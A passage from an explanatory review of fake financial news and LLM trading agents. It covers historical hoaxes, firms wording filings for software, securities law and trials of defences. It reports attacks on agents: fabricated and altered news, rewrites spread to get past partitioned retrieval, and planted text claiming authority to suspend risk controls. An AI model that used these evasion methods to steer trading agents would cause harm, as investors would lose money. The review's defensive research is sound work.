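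Over the three days after publication, abnormal trading volume rose over 50% more for the fake articles than for the others. Among the smallest companies (those no bigger than the smallest tenth on the New York Stock Exchange), prices rose an average of 8% over six months, but within a year they had fallen to 2.5% below where they started. Large companies' prices did not move.

The articles may not have caused all of the 8%. Kogan and colleagues found that small companies tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time, and that insiders positioned themselves to profit. The articles were one part of a campaign, which a company might well time for when its shares were already attracting interest. Even so, the contrast with Emulex is plausible, because Emulex's managers wanted the truth out within minutes, whereas Biozone's chief scientist had paid for the article himself.

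A third party can issue the correction. *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) describes a case in which another Seeking Alpha author used a drug company's filings to rebut a paid article about it, and the company's share price fell by 20%.

### How the researchers found more fakes

Kogan and colleagues wanted to study far more than 171 articles, so they turned to software that scores the "authenticity" of a text from its style. Psychologists had found that liars tend to say "I" less, write shorter sentences and give fewer details of time and place. The researchers tried the software on the articles whose status they knew:

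| Software's verdict | Known fakes | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 17 | 1 |
| Not fake | 17 | 148 |
| Unclassified | 137 | 185 |

It wrongly flagged only one ordinary article but missed 90% of the fakes. It may do worse on new articles, because the researchers had used these same ones to calibrate it. Zhang and Stadie's language models flagged nearly every fake, but also almost half of the genuine passages.

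When Kogan and colleagues applied the software to about 350,000 articles from Seeking Alpha and its rival Motley Fool, it labelled 2.8% as fake. They estimated that an article with that label had, on average, only a 45% chance of being fake. Fakes made up a third of the test set but are much rarer on the sites, so even a low rate of false alarms means many genuine articles are labelled fake. That would help explain why the price pattern in this larger set was similar but much weaker.

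The same problem affects the University of Colorado work, which people might otherwise take for independent confirmation. Liu and Moss used Kogan and colleagues' method on Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018 and dropped those it couldn't classify. Of the 125,475 that remained, it labelled 2.5% as fake. (A 2017 paper on an Arizona State University conference site, *Fake News in Financial Markets*, isn't a separate study either. It is an early draft by Kogan and colleagues.)

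Liu and Moss found that articles that software flagged as likely fakes were most common on the day before a company announced its earnings and fell back to their usual level within two days of the announcement. Other articles peaked the day after the announcement and remained common for eight days. They argue that liars want an audience but prefer to avoid competing with new company figures, which readers can use to check a claim. If so, an automated analyst would receive the most false text just when its owner most wanted a forecast. But earnings previews contain many words like "could" and "should", which the software treats as signs of deception, so honest previews might produce some of the same pattern.

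The study measures reactions by trading volume and volatility, so it doesn't show how far prices moved or for how long. Its most striking price fall is a single case from 2018, when a pseudonymous author claimed in an article that 310% of Farmland Partners' earnings for the previous year might be made up. The shares fell by more than 40% in a day, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*. People behind the article had bet that the shares would fall.

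After the SEC exposed the fraud, honest authors also lost influence. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), the published version of the study by Kogan and colleagues, reports that trading in response to articles about small companies then fell by 23.5%, whether or not the articles were genuine. Reactions to the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* did not change in the same way. Readers began to use the words "fake" and "fraud" more in their comments, but those comments didn't predict which articles were fake. This is roughly consistent with the theory of cheap talk, which implies that readers who can't identify the lies will discount everything from the same channel.

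### Choosing words for software

Companies can also influence automated readers lawfully, by choosing words to suit the software. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether companies do this. It measured machine readership by how often programs downloaded a company's filings and by the share of the company owned by investors with AI capabilities. Program downloads of annual and quarterly reports grew from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

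Companies with more machine readers wrote filings that software could process more easily and used fewer words that software scores as negative. But those companies might have had more good news to report, so Cao and colleagues looked at what happened after 2011, when two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, which programs could then count. Good news should reduce negative words of every kind, so a drop mainly in the listed words would suggest that companies were writing for the programs.

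Cao and colleagues found that companies avoided words that algorithms treat as negative more than words that only dictionaries for human readers treat as negative. They attribute the change after 2011 to machine readership, and they used the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, as a second test. Executives of companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited to software that analyses speech.

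The comparison is good evidence against the good-news explanation, but weaker evidence against the possibility that human analysts at the same investment firms also began to use the list. If they did, companies may have been writing partly for people. The findings also cover only what companies wrote, and don't establish that any program paid too much for a share as a result.

They also don't show how companies write for today's models. Replacing one listed word with a milder one should fool a program that counts words more easily than it would fool a model that reads the sentence. But a company can now give its draft report to the same models that investors use and rewrite it until the summary is favorable.

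Suppose a company's sales fall by 12% and it writes "demand moderated" instead of "demand deteriorated". The company has invented nothing, and it has put its name to both the wording and the sales figure, which appear in the same document. An AI analyst can correct for the wording by giving more weight to the accounts. It can't correct for a false report of an arrest this way, because the report comes with no true figure to check it against. Soft wording still does some harm if companies with many machine readers use it more than others, because software that ranks companies by tone will then rank them wrongly. Cao and colleagues warn that writing for machines could lead to manipulation and collusion.

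### What the law forbids

US law forbids fraud in the sale or purchase of securities. The SEC charged Jakob under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Rule 10b-5 also covers true statements that mislead because they leave out something important, so careful wording does not always make a statement lawful. A harmless hoax such as Germain's hot-dog page would fall outside these provisions because it has no connection with a securities trade.

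Section 17(b) of the 1933 Act deals with the Seeking Alpha scheme more directly. An author can lawfully promote a share he owns if he discloses the holding, but he can't conceal that the company, a broker-dealer or an underwriter is paying him.

These rules all apply whether a person or a program reads the false text. Wang and Saxena note that regulators treat manipulation through social media as a breach of existing rules.

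Enforcement depends on finding the author. The FBI arrested Jakob within a week. He received 44 months in prison, and a court ordered him to hand over about $353,000 and pay a $102,642 penalty, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). The person who wrote the Farmland Partners article stayed anonymous through almost two years of court proceedings.

### Has a language-model agent lost money this way?

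Nobody seems to have publicly traced a confirmed market loss to a language-model agent that read planted news. The Emulex and Associated Press hoaxes happened before such agents existed, and the losses in the trading experiments are simulated. Wang and Saxena have good reason to cite such a loss, but they use the Associated Press tweet as their precedent.

This is only weak evidence that no such loss has occurred. Robinhood's customers have been able to connect agents only since May 2026, and someone whose agent sold on a false story might notice only a bad trade. To prove the cause, an investigator would need the exact text the agent read and the order it placed, and would then have to rerun the agent several times without the false story. The customer, the broker and the model's developer may each hold part of that record, and none has much reason to publish it.

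## Trials of defences

A trial of a defence has to report both the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of genuine items that the system wrongly discards, because an operator could stop every false story by ignoring all news.

In a feed of 10 fakes and 1,000 true reports, a hypothetical filter that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly blocks 5% of true reports would stop 9 fakes and 50 true reports. That would leave one fake in 951 items instead of 10 in 1,010, but about 85% of the blocked items would be true. The filter is worth having only if acting on a fake does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as missing a true report. The 50 lost reports may also matter more than average, because surprising true reports look more like fakes, and surprising news is what moves prices.

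### Warning the model

Wan and colleagues, who built the MisBelief test, propose a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model reads each piece of evidence, describes how it may be intended to mislead (by selective citation, for example), and puts that description in front of the evidence as a warning, without removing anything. The idea is that a reader may recognise what a text is meant to achieve even when the facts can't be checked.

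The fabricated evidence raised GPT-5's average belief in hard false claims from 1.94 to 3.91 on the five-point scale. Warnings written by GPT-4.1 lowered it to 2.81, reversing just over half of the rise. Warnings from GPT-5 lowered it only to 3.37, and those from Qwen2.5-72B to 3.51. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a model is good at recognising its own kind of deception. An operator can't count on using the same model as the attacker, so the smaller effects are probably a better guide to how well warnings would work in practice.

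Their main results cover only false claims, so the second number is unknown. A model that sees a warning about deception before every report might well believe true reports less too. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed true reports less after the much milder note about shared sources.

The evidence that intent is recognisable has a similar gap. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as directly or indirectly supporting its claim. But a genuine report of an arrest also supports the claim that the arrest happened, so this result shows that GPT-5 can tell whether a text supports a claim, but not that it can recognise deceit. Wan and colleagues could fill this gap fairly easily because they already have the 1,600 genuine articles from which they made their false claims.

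### Spotting altered financial news

False claims are even harder to detect when most of the text is true. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RFC-Bench, a test built from news published on Yahoo Finance in 2025. GPT-4.1 altered each of 1,826 paragraphs by reversing the direction of a claim, changing a number (revenue growth of 8% might become 28%), exaggerating the tone or substituting a different cause. Financial experts then reviewed the results.

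When shown a single paragraph and asked whether it was accurate, the best of 15 models was right 53.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 45.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The best model flagged altered paragraphs only about seven percentage points more often than genuine ones. Worked examples in the prompt helped a little, but no model reached 60%.

The models did far better when they saw the original beside the altered version and had to name the kind of change. GPT-5 Mini was right 97.7% of the time. This task was much easier, because the prompt stated that the text had been changed and which version was the original. Comparison is still practical when an altered article is attributed to a known outlet, because a program can fetch the outlet's own copy. It isn't possible for a wholly invented event, which has no original.

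Jiang and colleagues argue that the models accept plausible text too readily, citing a financial professional who scored 71.5% on 80 of the paragraphs without seeing the originals. The comparison is weak because it rests on one person, and a finance student scored 57.5%. The description also suggests that all 80 paragraphs had been altered, in which case someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The professional did no better than chance on changed numbers, which isn't surprising, since a reader can't tell from a sentence about 28% growth that the true figure was 8%.

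### Filtering and dividing a forecaster's archive

Zhang and Stadie ran the most complete trial, measuring both what their defences stopped and how much they harmed performance on days without an attack. In the first defence, the forecasting model reads each of its five passages separately and discards any it judges fabricated before making a forecast.

The second defence, partitioned retrieval, splits the archive into eight parts, runs a separate forecast on each, and reports the median. A false article sits in only one part, so however it is written, it can distort only one of the eight forecasts, and one extreme forecast hardly moves the median.

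| Defence | Opposing forecasts reversed, without and with the defence | Decisions changed when nobody attacks | Decisions changed by a plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 74% / 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 82% / 14% | 21% | 9% |

The filter cut reversals to roughly the rate that Zhang and Stadie saw when the forecaster had never read the false article. But it discarded 34% of genuine passages as well as 99.7% of the fakes. At those rates, it would remove all 10 fakes and about 340 true reports from the hypothetical feed of 1,010 items. Only 37% of the forecasts that were confident without the filter stayed confident in the same direction with it.

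Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy on days without an attack, but the undefended forecasters picked the right direction for a stock only 48% of the time. If the genuine news wasn't helping them, an accuracy test could hardly detect the harm from discarding some of it. The same filter might reduce a good forecaster's accuracy much more.

The figures for partitioned retrieval need a different caution, because they compare an article that all eight forecasts read with an article that only one could read. When Zhang and Stadie let the systems run their own searches on another set of questions, the defence cut reversals only from 22% to 14%, because an ordinary search usually missed the article. The median also suppresses a true story that only one newspaper has, just as it suppresses a fake. With partitioned retrieval, the response to a genuine new article fell by about a third.

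An attacker can get past either defence with a small change. Against partitioned retrieval, four articles describing the same invented event from different angles raised reversals from 15% to 38%, because they landed in several parts of the archive. Against the filter, Zhang and Stadie took genuine articles and changed one fact in each. The filter removed 35% of these, almost exactly the rate for genuine passages, so it apparently could not detect them. This agrees with the RFC-Bench result. However, the altered articles were less persuasive than invented ones, and reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore reverse only 32% instead of 74%.

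Together, the two defences held reversals to 11% or less against four articles of either kind. Sixteen altered articles raised the rate to 18%. Zhang and Stadie describe this as a defeat for the defences, although 18% is only twice the rate they measured with no false article in the context. A better reason for hesitation is that the combined system discarded 39% of genuine news, changed 29% of ordinary decisions, and needed 48 model calls where a simple forecaster needs one. Dividing the archive also requires control over it, which a system that searches the open web lacks.

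### Defences against planted instructions

Several companies and research groups offer protection for models that read outside text, but most of it addresses prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields scan documents for hidden instructions. StruQ puts the operator's instructions and the outside text in separate channels and trains the model to follow instructions only from the first. Other methods look inside the model for signs that reading a document has changed its task.

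Wang and Saxena argue that these defences cannot detect a false report of an arrest, because it contains no instruction, arrives in the channel meant for data, and leaves the model on its original task of trading on the news. They infer this from how the defences work and did not test them against their false stories, but the argument seems right.

Filters that look for false content are limited by a different problem, the overlap between fakes and genuine reports described in the section on theory. Larger models offer at best partial protection, judging by the results in the trading experiments.

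### Several agents instead of one

Some trading systems divide the work among several models. Wang and Saxena tested whether this helps by giving the same false texts to one agent and to three teams. The first team is a chain in which a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the second, three analysts work separately, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In the third, three analysts debate for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

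| False text | One agent | Chain | Separate analysts and aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A shift in opinion | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Invented agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to what reaches the trader. In the chain and aggregator designs, another model compares the story with the other evidence and gives the trader a hedged summary. In the debate design, the analysts repeat the story to one another until it looks like a consensus. The story appeared in some analyst's output in every run of all three designs, so none removed it at the start.

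A simpler explanation also fits the result. The trader in the debate reads the full record, while the other traders read a summary, which may omit the named source and urgent wording that made the story effective in other tests. Adding a summariser between the debate and the trader would show which explanation is right.

The sample is small, with one text of each kind, eight stocks and five runs for each combination, so 12% could mean that the order for a single stock changed in every run. Wang and Saxena also compared each team's orders under attack with its own orders on ordinary news, in case some teams trade less in general. This comparison left the aggregator's figure at about 10% and raised the debate's to 84%.

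How much the aggregator interferes with the response to genuine news is much less certain. Wang and Saxena put its false-positive rate at about zero because it agreed with the single agent on ordinary news for all eight stocks. For seven of them, though, both had decided not to trade. The test included no true story that should have changed the decision.

Most of the study's planted text came with an adversarial marker, which may also have helped the teams, since an analyst could have passed it on as a reason for doubt. If so, the aggregator would do worse against a real attack. If the marker didn't help, the aggregator would presumably also ignore a true report of an arrest about seven times out of eight when it was worded the same way.

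Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, ran a larger comparison and concluded that no arrangement is inherently robust. Their systems traded Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 days in early 2026. Three analysts covered prices, social posts and news, and the attacker replaced 10% of the news articles with false ones. The table gives the share of decisions that switched to the attacker's choice, leaving out days when the system would have made that choice anyway:

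| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, pushed to sell | GPT-4.1, pushed to buy | Qwen3, pushed to sell | Qwen3, pushed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise after reading one another | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| Separate analysts, one decision-maker | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The last row is closest to Wang and Saxena's successful design, and its rate ranges from 5.6% to 66.7%. Their 9% is therefore unlikely to be a fixed property of the design. (Gaps of a few points mean little, since repeated runs differed by about four points on average, and the last column rests on only 45 to 106 decisions for each arrangement.)

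With GPT-4.1, majority voting blocked almost every push to sell but failed against nearly half of the pushes to buy. Voting protects well only when the honest analysts agree, because an attacker who controls one analyst out of three needs just one more vote. On about 45% of the relevant days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the false news was enough to create a majority.

An operator might also choose an arrangement based on its returns. Majority voting had the highest returns when nobody interfered, beating a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points, but false news that encouraged buying erased nearly all of that lead. The design with one decision-maker led by 5.4 points and lost four points to the false news.

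Dividing the work among agents helped on average. When Na and colleagues pooled three attacks that encouraged buying, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and between 29% and 48% of the time against the teams, although two of the attacks used planted instructions or tampering. Sua and colleagues found that giving analysts separate sources dilutes the influence of planted social posts. The benefit probably depends on the attacker reaching only one of the sources. When Na and colleagues corrupted two of the three voters, the success rate for false news rose from 44% to 69%.

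### Training a model to resist persuasion

Another approach is to train the model itself to resist argument. Huang and colleagues did this, but did not test whether their models would still accept a valid correction.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal generated branching conversations in which models argued for right and wrong answers, then trained models to prefer the replies that led to the right one. Models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good corrections, and models trained only to accept it became easier to mislead. Training for both gave the best overall results on a mix of good corrections and misleading arguments.

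Persuasion training needs questions with known answers, such as trivia. A model can learn from these to rely on its stored knowledge when somebody argues against it. But it has no stored answer about this morning's news, so the training may help most with settled facts. Researchers could test whether it also helps with news by giving a trained model true and false reports of recent events and comparing how far each kind moves its estimates.

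### Checking who published a report

Wang and Saxena propose five defences that use more than the text of a single item, but they measured only the aggregator. The strictest of the others is a provenance rule, under which an agent would act only on claims that the company itself had signed, for example in a filing with the US securities regulator. Na and colleagues also recommend provenance checks but did not test them.

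Checking a signature takes almost no time, but a signed statement may not arrive for days. A US company, for example, generally has four business days to file notice that its finance chief has resigned. Companies rarely confirm damaging leaks about themselves, so a signed statement may never come. A signature also fails when an attacker controls the publisher's account, as in the Associated Press hoax, or deceives the publisher, as Mark Jakob deceived Internet Wire.

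In cases like these, intelligence analysts grade the source and the information separately. In the system used by NATO countries, a letter from A to F describes how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 to 6 describes how credible the particular report is. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. A single trust score would hide any difference between the two grades. The false tweet about explosions at the White House, for example, would have earned a good letter because the Associated Press is usually right, but a poor number because nobody else at the White House had reported an explosion.

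None of the trials described here gave a model both grades. A test could pair both good and bad sources with confirmed and unconfirmed reports, and check whether the model gives less weight to an unconfirmed report from a good source without ignoring it. The system would also have to pass the grades through every step before the forecast. Lu and Zhang's system may have lost the publisher's name during those steps.

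### Waiting for a second source

Corroboration may catch a lie that comes through a genuine account, which a provenance check would miss. It works only if the second report is independent of the first, as the calculation for copied reports showed. None of the academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed combines corroboration with a provenance check, so there is little existing practice to learn from.

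Partitioned retrieval is the defence that has come closest to being tested. It lets a story change the forecast only if the story appears in several parts of the archive, but four rewrites of one fabricated story were often enough to change it. A better check would trace each article's claim to its origin. Software can follow links and look for phrases such as "according to", but it can't trace a source that an article doesn't name. An attacker can also invent separate sources, so the claim needs to appear in a second outlet that the attacker can't write for.

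The main drawback is the delay. Nasdaq halted trading in Emulex 59 minutes after the false press release went out, so an agent that waited an hour would have avoided the hoax. But if it also waited an hour after every true report, it would often trade at a price that already reflected the news. Researchers could measure the effect of the delay using old news, without planting false reports. For a sample of true first reports, they would record how long a second outlet took to confirm the story independently and how far the price moved in the meantime.

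### Limiting what one report can do

Wang and Saxena propose that an agent should need stronger evidence for larger trades, and that no single unverified item should be able to change the portfolio by more than a set fraction.

If an account can spend $20,000, a 5% limit caps the trade at $1,000. In the simulation, false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000. If the price then fell by 10% when the company denied the story, the owner would lose about $1,600 without the limit and $100 with it. The limit also reduces gains from true news. If the story was real and the price rose by 10%, the owner would gain $100 instead of about $1,600, unless confirmation arrived in time to buy more. The agent can make the limited trade without delay.

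The usual attack success rate would show no benefit from this defence, because it counts any changed order as a success, whether ten shares are sold or a thousand. A trial would have to compare the money lost on false stories with the money forgone on true ones. Wang and Saxena describe a version that scores each item for trust and sets the limit based on that score, but they report no results for it.

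If the limit applies to each item separately, an attacker can move the whole account by posting twenty items, so the limit should apply to each claim or each day. A limit on selling could also leave the owner holding a falling share after a true report.

The limit should be written in ordinary code rather than as an instruction to a model. In Na and colleagues' tests, one agent managed risk and made the final decision. When they added text claiming authority to suspend the risk controls to that agent's input, the system did what the attacker wanted on more than 95% of the days they could test. Someone who only publishes news could not reach that input directly, but a limit in code would have held even against an attacker who could.

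### Asking a person

The value of human review depends on what the reviewer can do. People who see only the text have no great advantage. The specialists in the MisBelief study found most of the fabricated evidence credible, and the professional in the RFC-Bench study couldn't identify altered numbers. A reviewer who can telephone the company to check a claim is in a much better position.

None of the trials here had a human reviewer screen stories before they reached a trading agent. Such a trial would need to give reviewers a mixture of true and false stories, with and without time to make enquiries, and record both the fakes they approved and the true stories they rejected. It should also run long enough to see whether reviewers start approving everything, which is likely if nearly all the stories are true.

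A filter can make human review manageable. If the hypothetical filter from the start of this section sent its 59 suspect items to a person instead of deleting them, and each took five minutes to check, the review would take about five hours. The 50 true reports among them would be delayed rather than lost. But the tenth fake, which the filter missed, would still reach the agent without review.
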